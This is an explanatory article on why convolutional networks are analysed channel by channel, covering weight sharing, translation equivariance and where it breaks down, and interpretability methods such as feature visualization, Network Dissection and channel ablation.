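# Why convolutional networks are analysed by channel, and where the assumption of spatial invariance fails

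## What are a filter, a channel and a neuron in a convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network is a neural network that processes images, or other data on a grid, by applying small arrays of learned weights at every position of the input. Engineers were using such networks to read characters by the 1990s. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) traces their present popularity to 2012, when a deep convolutional network beat the previous best result in the ImageNet challenge, a contest to classify photographs.

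Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes and how, first have to choose a unit to study. In convolutional networks they usually choose the channel, which is the entire grid of outputs that one array of weights produces, and seldom study the output at each position separately. This choice relies on the assumption that the array detects the same pattern wherever the pattern appears in the image, which is exactly true of an idealised layer but only roughly true of a real network.

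### From a filter to a map

The basic unit of a convolutional network is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases.

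The most direct way to build a layer is to give every neuron its own weight for every input. This is called a dense layer, and for images it needs impractically many weights. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a one-megapixel greyscale photograph, for which a dense layer of only 1,000 neurons needs a billion weights and one with a neuron for each pixel needs a trillion.

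In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its input from a small window around its own position, and all the neurons apply the same array of weights to their windows. This array is called the filter, or kernel.

Take a 3 by 3 filter whose three rows all read −1, 0, 1. Over a patch of uniform grey the positive and negative products cancel, and the output is 0. Over a patch whose left column is black (0) and whose right column is white (1), the output is 3. The layer computes this number with the filter centred on one pixel, moves the filter one pixel along, computes again, and writes each result at the matching place in a new grid. The finished grid has high values wherever the image goes from dark to light, reading left to right. In symbols, before the nonlinearity:

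H(i, j) = u + Σ K(a, b) · X(i + a, j + b)

Here X is the image, K the filter, u the bias and H the new grid, and the sum runs over the offsets a and b inside the window. The position (i, j) appears in the index of the image and nowhere in the weights or the bias. Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, points out that the sharing extends to the nonlinearity as well, so nothing in the whole operation varies with position. (Mathematicians would call this operation cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the filter first. With learned weights the difference has no practical effect.)

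### Channels, layers and the count of neurons

A colour photograph has three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue, so a 3 by 3 filter on it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. At each position, the filter multiplies each weight by the matching number in the image and adds up the products across all three colours to give one number. These numbers form a single map, and a filter produces only one map regardless of how many channels the input has.

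One map records one pattern, so a layer needs many filters. Stacking their maps, called channels or feature maps, gives an array with a height, a width and a number of channels. This array is the input to the next layer, whose filters span all its channels. A layer that turns a colour image into 64 channels with 3 by 3 filters has 27 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 1,792 parameters. Dive into Deep Learning notes that this number is the same for an image of any size.

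A neuron, in the strict sense, is one entry of the array. It belongs to one channel at one position and has a single value for each image. *Feature Visualization*, an article on the interpretability of image classifiers, denotes a neuron by three indices, x and y for the position and z for the channel. It denotes a channel by fixing z and letting x and y vary.

A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, a plausible size for the middle of an image classifier, has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 neurons but only 512 filters. Describing every neuron separately takes 196 times as many descriptions as describing every channel, although the 196 neurons within a channel all have identical weights. If the layer's filters are 3 by 3 and its input also has 512 channels, it has about 2.4 million parameters. With separate weights at each position, it would have about 462 million.

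### What happens to position on the way through the network

The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the input image that can affect it. In a first layer of 3 by 3 filters, that region is 3 by 3 pixels. A neuron in a second such layer takes its input from a 3 by 3 block of first-layer neurons, whose windows overlap, so its receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels. In a third layer it is 7 by 7. Neurons deep in a network can therefore respond to a whole face or car, even though the filters are small.

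A 3 by 3 filter cannot be centred on a border pixel without extending past the edge, so a 14 by 14 map would shrink to 12 by 12. Border pixels would also contribute to fewer outputs than interior ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation* calculates that, with a 5 by 5 filter, a pixel in the interior contributes to 25 outputs and a pixel in the corner to only one. The usual remedy is zero padding, in which the layer surrounds its input with zeros and applies the filter over them too. This preserves the map's size, but neurons near the border then take part of their input from the added zeros, which can make a channel's behaviour depend on position.

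The stride is the number of positions the filter moves between applications. At stride 1, the filter is applied at every position. At stride 2, it is applied at every second position in each direction, so the map is about half as high and half as wide. For an input n positions wide, a filter k wide, p zeros of padding on each side and stride s, the output width is (n + 2p − k) / s, rounded down, plus 1. With a 3 by 3 filter and one zero of padding on each side, a map 28 wide stays 28 wide at stride 1 and becomes 14 wide at stride 2.

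Pooling also shrinks maps, normally without learned weights. It replaces each small window of a channel, often 2 by 2, with the largest value in the window or the mean. Global average pooling replaces each entire channel with a single number, its mean over all positions.

Many classifiers apply global average pooling just before a final dense layer that turns the features into class scores. A dense layer placed directly on the 14 by 14 by 512 array has 100,352 weights for each class, so training can give a channel's top left corner a very different weight from its centre. After global average pooling, the dense layer has only 512 weights per class, one for each channel's average, so the scores don't depend on where in the map an activation occurred.

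### Equivariance and invariance

This literature often uses one name for both translation equivariance and translation invariance. A function f is translation equivariant if shifting its input image X shifts its output by the same amount and changes nothing else, so f(TX) = T f(X) for any shift T. It is translation invariant if shifting the input does not change the output, so f(TX) = f(X).

Dive into Deep Learning illustrates the difference between equivariance and invariance with the "Where's Waldo" picture books, in which the reader searches a crowd for a man in a striped jersey. A filter that matched Waldo would produce a map with a peak at his location. The map is equivariant because the peak would move with him if he moved. The answer to "is Waldo anywhere in this picture?" should be invariant, meaning that it should not change when he moves. The network can get this answer by taking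 the maximum of the map, which discards his location.

Because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, it is equivariant to translation at stride 1 and away from the borders. According to LeCun (2010), each filter detects a particular feature at every location, and translating the input translates the output but leaves it otherwise unchanged. When people speak of the "spatial invariance" of convolutional networks, they usually mean that a filter detects the same pattern wherever it appears. The phrase is partly justified because the detection rule is the same at every position, but the map it produces shifts with the input.

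The term "invariant" fits a single neuron less well than it fits a channel. A neuron has a fixed position, so if the pattern moves away, the neuron's output drops and another neuron in the same channel takes on its earlier value. Only a summary of the whole channel, such as its maximum or mean, can stay constant.

### Where the design came from

Repeating one detector across the image goes back to a model of the visual system. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) wanted to fix a fault in his earlier network, the cognitron, which treated the same pattern at two positions as two different patterns. He based the design on Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual cortex, in which cells at higher stages respond to more complicated features and are less sensitive to exact position.

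Fukushima grouped the cells of each layer into "cell-planes". All the cells in a plane have the same pattern of input connections, shifted in position from one cell to the next, so they have "receptive fields of the same function, but at different positions". The network learned without labels. When it received a pattern, a strongly responding cell could become the representative of its plane. The learning rule strengthened that cell's connections and made the same change to the connections of every other cell in the plane, which kept the plane uniform. Fukushima conceded that nobody knew whether connections in real nervous systems change together in this way.

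Fukushima's simulated network had 24 planes in every layer after the input. In the first of these layers, each plane had 16 by 16 cells, so the layer had 6,144 cells. The planes shrank with depth until each had only one cell in the last layer. After the network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, each digit activated only one cell in the last layer, wherever the digit appeared in the input. The early planes were therefore equivariant and the last layer was invariant, although Fukushima did not use those terms. He also observed that a whole plane of the neocognitron corresponds to one cell of the earlier cognitron, which is very close to treating a channel as one unit.

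In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), Le Cun, Boser and colleagues combined the same layout with backpropagation, a training method that uses the error at the output to work out how to change each weight. Their data were handwritten digits from zip codes on United States mail. They argued for shared weights because a feature detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others, partly because the features of a distorted character may be slightly out of their usual place.

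The first layer of their network had four feature maps of 24 by 24 units. The 576 units in each map shared 26 weights, 25 for a 5 by 5 window and one for the bias. The researchers placed the 16 by 16 pixel digits in a 28 by 28 plane so that the filters would not run over an edge. The next layer averaged each 2 by 2 block of a map. The whole network had 4,635 units and 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters.

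Most of those parameters were outside the convolutional part. The ten output units, one per digit, formed a dense layer. Each had a separate weight for each of the 192 units before it, and therefore for each position. Including one bias per output unit, this layer had 1,930 parameters, three quarters of the total. So from the start, a network could share weights strictly in its early layers and still treat positions differently at the end.

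Le Cun and colleagues wrote that weight sharing gives "a certain level of shift invariance", and explained in the same sentence that shifting the input shifts the result on the feature map. The property they described is equivariance, though it is still loosely called invariance.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

A second ambiguity in the same 1989 paper causes more trouble. The paper first describes a feature map as the result of scanning the image with "a single neuron", then, a sentence or two later, as a plane of many neurons with identical weights. Both descriptions are correct, and both are still used.

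Teaching material tends to count each position as a separate neuron. For example, the university slides *Introduction to Convolutional Networks* (Guerzhoy, 2016) explain that neurons in the higher layer share the same weights, so each detects the same feature at a different location.

The Circuits project was a series of articles in the online journal Distill, whose contributors tried to understand the well-known image classifier InceptionV1 piece by piece. Its opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), uses "neuron" to mean a channel. It proposes serious study of "individual neurons" and describes the connection between two of them as a 5 by 5 set of weights. Such a set links two channels, with one weight for each relative position, whereas at most one weight links two neurons in the strict sense.

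A companion article, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), uses "neuron" in both senses. It states that translating the image is equivalent to translating the neurons in the hidden layers, which makes sense only if each neuron has a position. It then discusses curve detectors as neurons that come in ten rotated copies, and each copy is a filter that the network applies everywhere. Even *Feature Visualization*, with its careful notation, has a caption that identifies "a particular neuron" only by layer and unit number.

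When Circuits reports that a neuron responds to curves of a certain orientation, it is describing a channel and assuming that position does not matter. This use of "neuron" also explains why the project's main page on Distill describes InceptionV1 as having only "around 10,000 unique neurons", which is a count of channels. If each position were counted separately, the 14 by 14 by 512 layer alone would have about ten times as many.

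## Why does weight sharing suggest treating a channel as one detector?

Contributors to Distill counted InceptionV1's units by channel, which treats all the neurons in a channel as copies of one another. The argument for this starts with a short proof that a convolutional layer is translation equivariant, which implies that the neurons in a channel all compute the same function. The proof does not show that they receive the same kinds of input or that later layers use their outputs in the same way, but an analyst who gives a whole channel one description usually assumes both.

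### Shifting the input shifts the map

The formula for a greyscale image needs one addition for deeper layers, which take many channels as input. Let p be a position, Xₘ the input's channel number m, Kₘ the part of the filter that applies to that channel, and u the bias. Before the nonlinearity, the filter produces the map

H(p) = u + Σₘ Σₐ Kₘ(a) · Xₘ(p + a)

The inner sum runs over the offsets a inside the window, and the outer sum runs over the input channels.

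Now shift the input by t, so that each channel's value at p is the value it used to have at p − t. If t is two columns to the right, the content of column 3 moves to column 5. Putting the shifted input into the formula gives a new map H′:

H′(p) = u + Σₘ Σₐ Kₘ(a) · Xₘ((p + a) − t)

= u + Σₘ Σₐ Kₘ(a) · Xₘ((p − t) + a)

= H(p − t)

The second line only regroups the terms inside the bracket, which gives the original formula with p − t in place of p. The new map is therefore the old map shifted by t. Cohen and Welling (2016) reach the same result in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* by a change of variable in the sum.

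The last step works only because K and u do not depend on p. If each position had its own weights, H′(p) would use the weights for p and H(p − t) would use those for p − t, so the two values would generally differ.

### Nonlinearities, normalisation and depth

A nonlinearity such as a ReLU applies the same function at every position, and a shift only moves the values, so applying them in either order gives the same result.

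Many networks also use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. In a trained network, all four numbers are fixed and are the same at every position in the channel, so batch normalisation applies the same function to each value separately, and the proof extends to it. Cohen and Welling state a similar condition for their more general layers, which remain equivariant only if each feature map uses one scale and one bias at every position.

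They also show that the sum of two equivariant maps is equivariant. This covers residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. Max pooling is equivariant too, provided the pooling window moves one position at a time.

Stacking layers needs one more line. If f and g are equivariant layers and T is a shift, then

g(f(TX)) = g(T f(X)) = T g(f(X))

Two equivariant layers in a row are therefore equivariant, and the same argument extends to any number of layers. Jansson, Maydanskiy and colleagues (2020) prove this by induction for images on a continuous plane in *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition*. So a channel in the tenth layer, like one in the first, is equivariant to shifts of the image itself. This matters for interpretability because the channels that researchers most want to describe, such as those for faces or cars, are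 deep in the network.

### A worked example in one dimension

For example, a channel might apply the filter (−1, 2, −1) to a row of seven pixels, with no bias, followed by a ReLU. Each neuron doubles the pixel at its own position, subtracts the two neighbouring pixels, and replaces a negative result with zero. The table shows the result for a row with a single 1 at position 3 and for a row with the 1 at position 5.

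| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first input and the second, the channel's neuron at position 3 drops from 2 to 0, and its neuron at position 5 rises from 0 to 2. An analyst who studied the two neurons separately would describe each as responding to an isolated 1, and only the position would differ.

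A second layer can combine these responses using the filter (1, 0, 1), a bias of −3 and another ReLU. If the input has 1s at positions 3 and 5, the first layer gives 2 at both positions, and the second layer gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 at position 4 and zero everywhere else. The second layer therefore detects two isolated 1s with one position between them. Moving the pair one step to the right moves the response to position 5 without any special design, because the second layer also applies the same filter at every position.

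### Shifts only

The proof doesn't carry over to other changes, such as rotation. For example, the 3 by 3 filter with rows of −1, 0, 1 no longer responds to a dark-to-light edge after a quarter turn of the image. The brightness then changes from top to bottom, so every row of the patch is uniform and the filter gives 0. Cohen and Welling derive the general rule that filtering a rotated image gives the same map as turning the filter the opposite way, applying it to the original image, and then rotating the result.

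If a network happens to learn rotated copies of one filter, the stack of channels is equivariant to those rotations, although no single channel is. The rotated curve detectors in the Circuits articles are roughly such a stack.

Jansson and colleagues give the example of a network that has one channel for the letter W and one for M. Turning a W upside down moves the response from the first channel to the second, and rearranging positions within a channel cannot undo this. They also prove that the only scale-invariant feature a network of this kind can have is one that gives the same output for every image. "The same pattern wherever it appears" therefore means the same pattern at the same size and orientation, and the argument for treating a channel as one detector covers only changes of position.

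### What the proof assumes

The proof makes three assumptions about the network and its input.

The formula assumes that the image has no border, because it uses X(p + a) for every offset. *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* (Kondor and Trivedi, 2018) makes this assumption explicit by extending every layer to an infinite grid and setting the image to zero outside its frame. In a finite network, neurons at the border can behave differently from the rest. For example, when the filter (−1, 2, −1) is applied to a row of 1s with zero padding, it gives 0 everywhere except at the two ends, where it gives 1.

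Leaving out the padding does not solve the problem. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero-Padding*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove that, in one-dimensional networks, unpadded convolution can fail to be equivariant when a pattern lies at the edge. They restore equivariance for patterns that stay inside the frame by adding enough zeros to record every partial overlap between filter and input. This widens the map at each layer, from seven positions to nine in the example above, whereas the usual padding keeps the width the same.

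Equivariance to every whole-pixel shift requires stride 1. Cohen and Welling point out that at stride 2, the map is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 2 pixels.

The proof assumes that the input contains no position signal. Suppose an engineer adds an input channel that holds each pixel's column number. Moving a cat to the right moves the cat's pixels but not the column numbers, so the new input is not a shifted copy of the old one and the proof doesn't apply.

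Images have borders, and most classifiers use strides or pooling, so the theorem is exact only for an idealised network, but it is still useful for diagnosis. If a channel in a trained network responds differently to the same pattern in the same surroundings at two positions, then one of the three assumptions must have failed somewhere between the image and that channel.

### The converse: equivariant linear layers must be convolutions

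Sharing weights is enough to make a layer equivariant, and for linear layers it is also necessary.

Take any linear layer, and let W(p, q) be the weight from input position q to output position p. Feed it an image that is zero except for a 1 at q. The output at p is then W(p, q). Now move the 1 to q + t. If the layer is equivariant, the output at p + t must equal the earlier output at p, so

W(p + t, q + t) = W(p, q) for every shift t

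Choosing t = −p gives W(p, q) = W(0, q − p). The weight depends only on the offset between input and output, so the layer applies the same filter at every position.

Cohen and Welling's 2016 paper proves only that convolution gives equivariance. Kondor and Trivedi proved the converse, for whole networks and for symmetries other than shifts. They showed that when the symmetries form a compact group, each layer of a network is equivariant if and only if it carries out a generalised convolution. A compact group is a family of transformations that is bounded in a certain sense, such as the rotations of a sphere. The shifts of an infinite plane are not a compact group, but Kondor and Trivedi note that their analysis still works for these shifts with small modifications.

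*A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (Cohen, Geiger and Weiler, 2018) covers shifts of the plane directly. Its proof follows the steps above for a much wider class of symmetries. Cohen, Geiger and Weiler call the theorem "convolution is all you need", but concede that it would not surprise a mathematician in the relevant field.

*A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (Kundu and Kondor, 2025) gives the most general version. It drops Cohen and colleagues' assumption that the layer can be written as an integral against a kernel. On a continuous plane, an extra term can then appear, for instance when the layer copies its input, though Kundu and Kondor consider it safe to ignore in practice. On a pixel grid, the copying layer is an ordinary convolution whose filter has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere.

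The converse allows filters of any size, even as wide as the image, so the small windows of convolutional networks are a separate design choice. It applies only to linear operations. Taking the maximum over a sliding window, for example, is equivariant but is not a convolution.

A channel is more than a convenient way to group neurons, because any linear layer that treats all positions alike must consist of filters, each applied everywhere. This is true even if an engineer stores the layer as a table of separate weights, and someone with only that table could recover the filters.

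### From the theorem to a method of analysis

Jansson and colleagues put equivariance in a form that is closer to what an analyst needs. The value of an equivariant map at position p equals its value at the origin after the image has moved so that p lies on the origin. One function, which they call the generator, therefore determines the entire map. This holds for nonlinear maps as well as linear ones, so it applies to a channel at any depth. Because each neuron has a limited receptive field, the generator depends only on a patch of the image. For every neuron in a channel,

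activation at p = g(patch around p)

with the same g throughout. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Steerable CNNs*, describe a single layer in this way, as one bank of filters applied to shifted copies of the input.

Shared weights meet the first condition for describing a channel by a single account, **same computation**. An experimenter who finds out how the neuron at the centre responds to a given patch also knows how every other neuron in the channel responds to that patch. Kondor and Trivedi give the example of a network that learns to recognise eyes in one part of the image and can then recognise them in any other part.

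But researchers rarely write down g, because for a neuron deep in a classifier it combines the weights of every layer below and is too large for a person to understand. Instead, they usually infer what a channel detects from the image patches that activate it, and its purpose from its effect on later layers. Each inference requires a further condition that weight sharing does not guarantee.

The second condition, **same inputs**, is that patches at different positions come from similar distributions. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) might be applied to images whose left half contains only isolated 1s and whose right half contains only long blocks of 1s. A block of three 1s gives the outputs 1, 0, 1, so the channel responds at both ends of a block. The channel therefore activates only at isolated points on the left and only at the ends of blocks on the right. An analyst who looked only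 at examples from the left would describe the channel as a detector of isolated points, which is wrong for the right half.

In this case, a single description is correct at every position, namely that the channel responds to any 1 with at least one 0 beside it. Because the channel performs the same computation everywhere, some such description must exist, but it might be hard to find or too broad to be informative. When the inputs are also similar everywhere, examples from any position are a fair sample of what activates the channel at every position.

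Cohen and Welling rely on a premise of this kind to explain why weight sharing works. They write that in most perception tasks, the data distribution and the correct labels are both "approximately invariant to shifts". They state this as background and do not measure it.

The success of convolutional networks is weaker evidence for the premise than it seems, as an experiment by Cohen and Welling suggests. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, in which objects mostly appear upright. Even so, when they trained networks that apply each filter in four orientations and their mirror images, the error of one 44-layer network fell from 9.45% to 6.46% with almost the same number of parameters. They conclude that the data need not be fully symmetric for this kind of sharing to help. The same is presumably true of shifts, so a network may benefit from sharing weights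 across positions that receive rather different inputs.

The third condition, **same use**, is that later layers treat the channel's activations alike at every position. Suppose a dense layer follows the one-dimensional example and, for one class, has a weight of +1 at position 3 and −1 at position 5. An isolated 1 at position 3 then raises the class score by 2, and an isolated 1 at position 5 lowers it by 2. The channel detects the same thing at both positions, but its activation is evidence for the class only at position 3.

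If the next layer is a convolution, it applies the same weights to the channel at every position, so the condition holds for that step under the proof's assumptions. With global average pooling before the final dense layer, the condition also holds for the class scores, but it may not hold if a dense layer is placed directly on the map.

The number of conditions an analyst needs depends on the claim. Predicting how a neuron will respond to a given patch requires only that the channel's neurons perform the same computation at every position. Saying what the channel's activity indicates about ordinary photographs also requires that they receive the same kinds of input, if the analyst generalises from some positions to all of them. Explaining the channel's part in the network's decisions further requires that later layers use the neurons' outputs in the same way at every position.

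Each condition also requires different evidence. Whether the computation is the same at every position depends largely on the network's design, including its padding, strides and any position signals. Whether the inputs are the same depends on the images, so inspecting the weights cannot establish it. Whether the outputs are used in the same way depends on the later layers and, where these are dense, on their learned weights.

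### How far the argument extends to vision transformers

Vision transformers, a later family of image models, also share weights across positions. They cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and apply the same weights to every token in each layer. Tokens exchange information through attention, which uses their contents to compute how much each token draws on the others. Without position information, shuffling the tokens would only shuffle the outputs, and the model could not distinguish a face from a jumble of its parts. Designers therefore supply position signals, commonly by adding to each token a learned list of numbers for its position. This violates the third assumption of the proof. A unit at position p computes g(token + signal for p), so its response to a given piece of image can vary with position even though g is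 the same everywhere. Attention also lets a unit draw on the whole image from the first layer on, so its activation no longer depends only on a surrounding patch. Some designs supply only the offset between two tokens, which restores equivariance for shifts by whole patches, away from the borders. In the other designs, the shared weights are a reason to try treating one unit across all tokens as a single detector, but an analyst has to test by experiment even whether the unit performs the same computation at every position.

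## How do researchers study a whole channel?

In a layer with 14 by 14 positions, a channel has 196 activations for every image, and an analyst has to combine them to describe the channel as a whole. Some methods average them, while others collect the activations from all positions of all images into one sample. Analysts who read the weights can skip this step, because the layer applies the same filter at every position. All these methods treat positions as interchangeable, but at different stages and under different conditions.

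### Synthesising an image that activates the channel

Feature visualization produces an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. The analyst first chooses which number to raise, called the objective. *Feature Visualization* lists several objectives, including the activation of a single neuron and that of an entire channel. Most of the article's images come from the channel objective.

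A program needs a single number to maximise, so researchers first reduce the channel's whole activation map to one. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) use the mean of the map, which has the same effect as using the sum. Every neuron in the channel contributes to the mean, so copies of the pattern tend to fill the image. Maximising a single neuron instead produces the pattern in one place, because only pixels in that neuron's receptive field affect its activation.

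The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows how this can affect interpretation. The filter (−1, 2, −1) is followed by a ReLU, and each of seven pixels can vary between 0 and 1. The neuron at position 4 reaches its maximum of 2 when pixel 4 is 1 and pixels 3 and 5 are 0. The other four pixels have no effect. With zero padding, the sum over the whole channel is highest, at 8, for the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Both results are correct, but an analyst who saw only the channel's image might conclude that the channel detects fine stripes, although the neuron's image shows an isolated 1.

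If every neuron in the channel performs the same computation, optimising an image for each of the 196 neurons would give the same pattern at 196 positions, so one optimisation is enough. The objective uses no photographs, so it does not require the inputs to be similar at every position, but other parts of the method make further assumptions about position.

Without constraints, the program tends to produce noisy, high-frequency patterns that activate the channel strongly but don't resemble anything in a photograph. One remedy is jitter, which shifts the image by a small random amount before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after a shift can build up. Jitter suits the channel objective better than the neuron objective, because a shift hardly changes the channel's total activation but moves the pattern away from the part of the image that a single neuron responds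 to.

Another remedy is to adjust the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. The article's justification is that if neighbouring pixels are correlated in the same way at every position, the frequencies vary independently and are easier to optimise. This assumes that photographs meet a version of the condition that inputs are similar everywhere.

A single image may show only one of the patterns that activate a channel. The article therefore adds a diversity term, which pushes several images to differ while the program optimises them together. To compare two images, it computes for each one a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels i and j is

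G(i, j) = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

where layer[x, y, i] is the activation of channel i at position (x, y) and the sum runs over all positions. The matrix records which channels are active together but not where, so two images with the same patterns in different places count as alike. In one case, the ordinary image suggested that a channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse images, some without eyes, pointed to fur texture instead, and the photographs that activated the channel included a spoon with a fur-like surface.

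### Matching channels to labelled concepts

A person still has to interpret an optimised image. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) named channels (which they call "units") automatically, by comparing each channel's maps with image regions that people had already labelled. They combined images from five existing datasets into one called Broden, which has labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels cover entire images, and the others mostly apply to individual pixels. When they merged the datasets, they dropped positional words such as "left" and "top", so a cat's left front leg is labelled "leg".

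For each channel, the algorithm runs every image through the network and collects the channel's activations at all positions. It then sets a threshold T that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. With 1,000 images and a 14 by 14 map, there would be 196,000 activations, 980 of them above T. The same T applies at every position in every image.

The maps are much coarser than the labels, so the program enlarges each map by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between positions with weighted averages of the nearest values. It places each activation at the centre of its neuron's receptive field. The pixels that reach T then form the channel's mask, M. For a concept with labelled region L, the score is the intersection over union:

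IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over all images that have at least one label from the concept's category. Suppose lamps cover 10,000 pixels in these images and the channel's mask covers 6,000, of which 2,000 lie on lamps. The union is then 14,000 pixels, and the score is 2,000 / 14,000, or 0.14.

Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and label it with the concept that scores highest. This cut-off is lenient. When the mask and the labelled region are equally large, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough. They found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

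Network Dissection does use location within each image, because the mask has to lie on the lamp to count. But it applies the same threshold at every location and adds up the overlaps. A channel that marked every lamp pixel in the top half of the images and none in the bottom half, where lamps are just as common, would score 0.5, more than twelve times the cut-off. It would be labelled "lamp", with no sign that the label is wrong for half of the positions.

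To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers 15 images for each channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted. In the last convolutional layer, the workers confirmed an earlier, human-written description for 194 of the 256 channels. For those 194 channels, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group accepted 91% of the human-written descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute these lower figures partly to Broden's small range of low-level colours and textures.

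Network Dissection also tested whether channels are special compared with other directions, which are weighted combinations of channels. Applying a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer gave 256 new directions that together carry exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that the individual channel is a meaningful unit in that network, but it is not evidence about position, because the rotation mixes channels the same way at every position and each new direction has its own map.

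The number of detectors varies with the network's design and training. Among the networks compared, the residual networks had the most distinct detectors and AlexNet the fewest. Networks trained on scenes had more than those trained on objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels and placing global average pooling after it produced many more detectors, although accuracy fell by 0.5%. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new concepts.

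*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined VGG-16, another classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some channels learned to detect objects even though the training labels were only for scenes.

### Removing a channel

A label describes what a channel responds to, but the network may hardly depend on that channel. To measure dependence, researchers use ablation. They set the channel's activations to a fixed value and record how much performance falls. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated entire feature maps, removing a channel's neurons at all positions together. They did this in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10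 and a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet.

Researchers set all of the channel's activations to zero. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, they also tried replacing each activation with its mean over the training set, calculated separately for each position in the map. This did more damage than zeroing, even though it preserves differences between positions and keeps activations in their usual range. The measured importance of a channel therefore depends partly on the value that replaces its activations.

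Morcos and colleagues then asked whether the most important channels are those that respond mainly to one class of image. For each channel, they averaged the activations over the whole map, then averaged the results over the test images of each class. If μ₁ is the highest class average and μ₂ the mean over all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A channel that averages 0.6 on cats and 0.2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The measure is 0 for a channel that is equally active for all classes and 1 for a channel that is active for only one.

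On CIFAR-10, removing more selective channels tended to do less harm (the rank correlation between selectivity and ablation damage was −0.428). Almost all of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet too, selective channels were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding the inputs that most activate a unit, may be misleading.

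That conclusion goes further than their measurements. As they point out, they tested selectivity for classes, not features. A channel that responds only to fur would be active for cats, dogs and bears, so it would have low class selectivity despite having a clear meaning. They also measured a channel's importance by its effect on the loss over the whole test set. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* instead ranked channels by their effect on the accuracy of one scene class at a time. A channel can be essential for one of 365 classes and still have little effect on the average across all of them.

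Averaging over the map before computing selectivity also loses information about where and how strongly the channel responds. Ablating a channel similarly measures only the net effect of all its positions. In the previous section's example, a dense layer gave a channel opposite weights at positions 3 and 5. If the activation is 2 at both, their contributions to the class score cancel, so removing the whole channel leaves the score unchanged, even though removing either neuron alone would change it by 2. This cancellation cannot happen after global average pooling.

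The ablation results on batch normalisation fit well with those of Network Dissection. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with batch normalisation were less affected by the removal of channels, and that their channels were less selective. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation reduced the number of interpretable channels. They suggested that it lets training rotate the axes of a layer more easily, which would spread concepts over many channels.

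### Reading the weights between channels

Ablation shows that a channel matters but not how the network builds it. To learn how, researchers in the Circuits project read the weights directly. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as a four-dimensional array, indexed by relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a small grid, such as 5 by 5, that an analyst can plot as an image. Each cell gives the effect of the input channel at one offset from the output neuron. The array has no index for absolute position, so the same grid describes the connection at every place in the map.

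The numbers in the grid are hard to interpret until the analyst knows what the two channels detect. Voss and colleagues therefore place a feature visualization of each channel beside the grid to label it, much like a variable name. For a car detector, they made a separate visualization for the input weights at each offset. The upper part of the grid responded to windows and the lower part to wheels, so the channel detects windows above wheels anywhere in the image.

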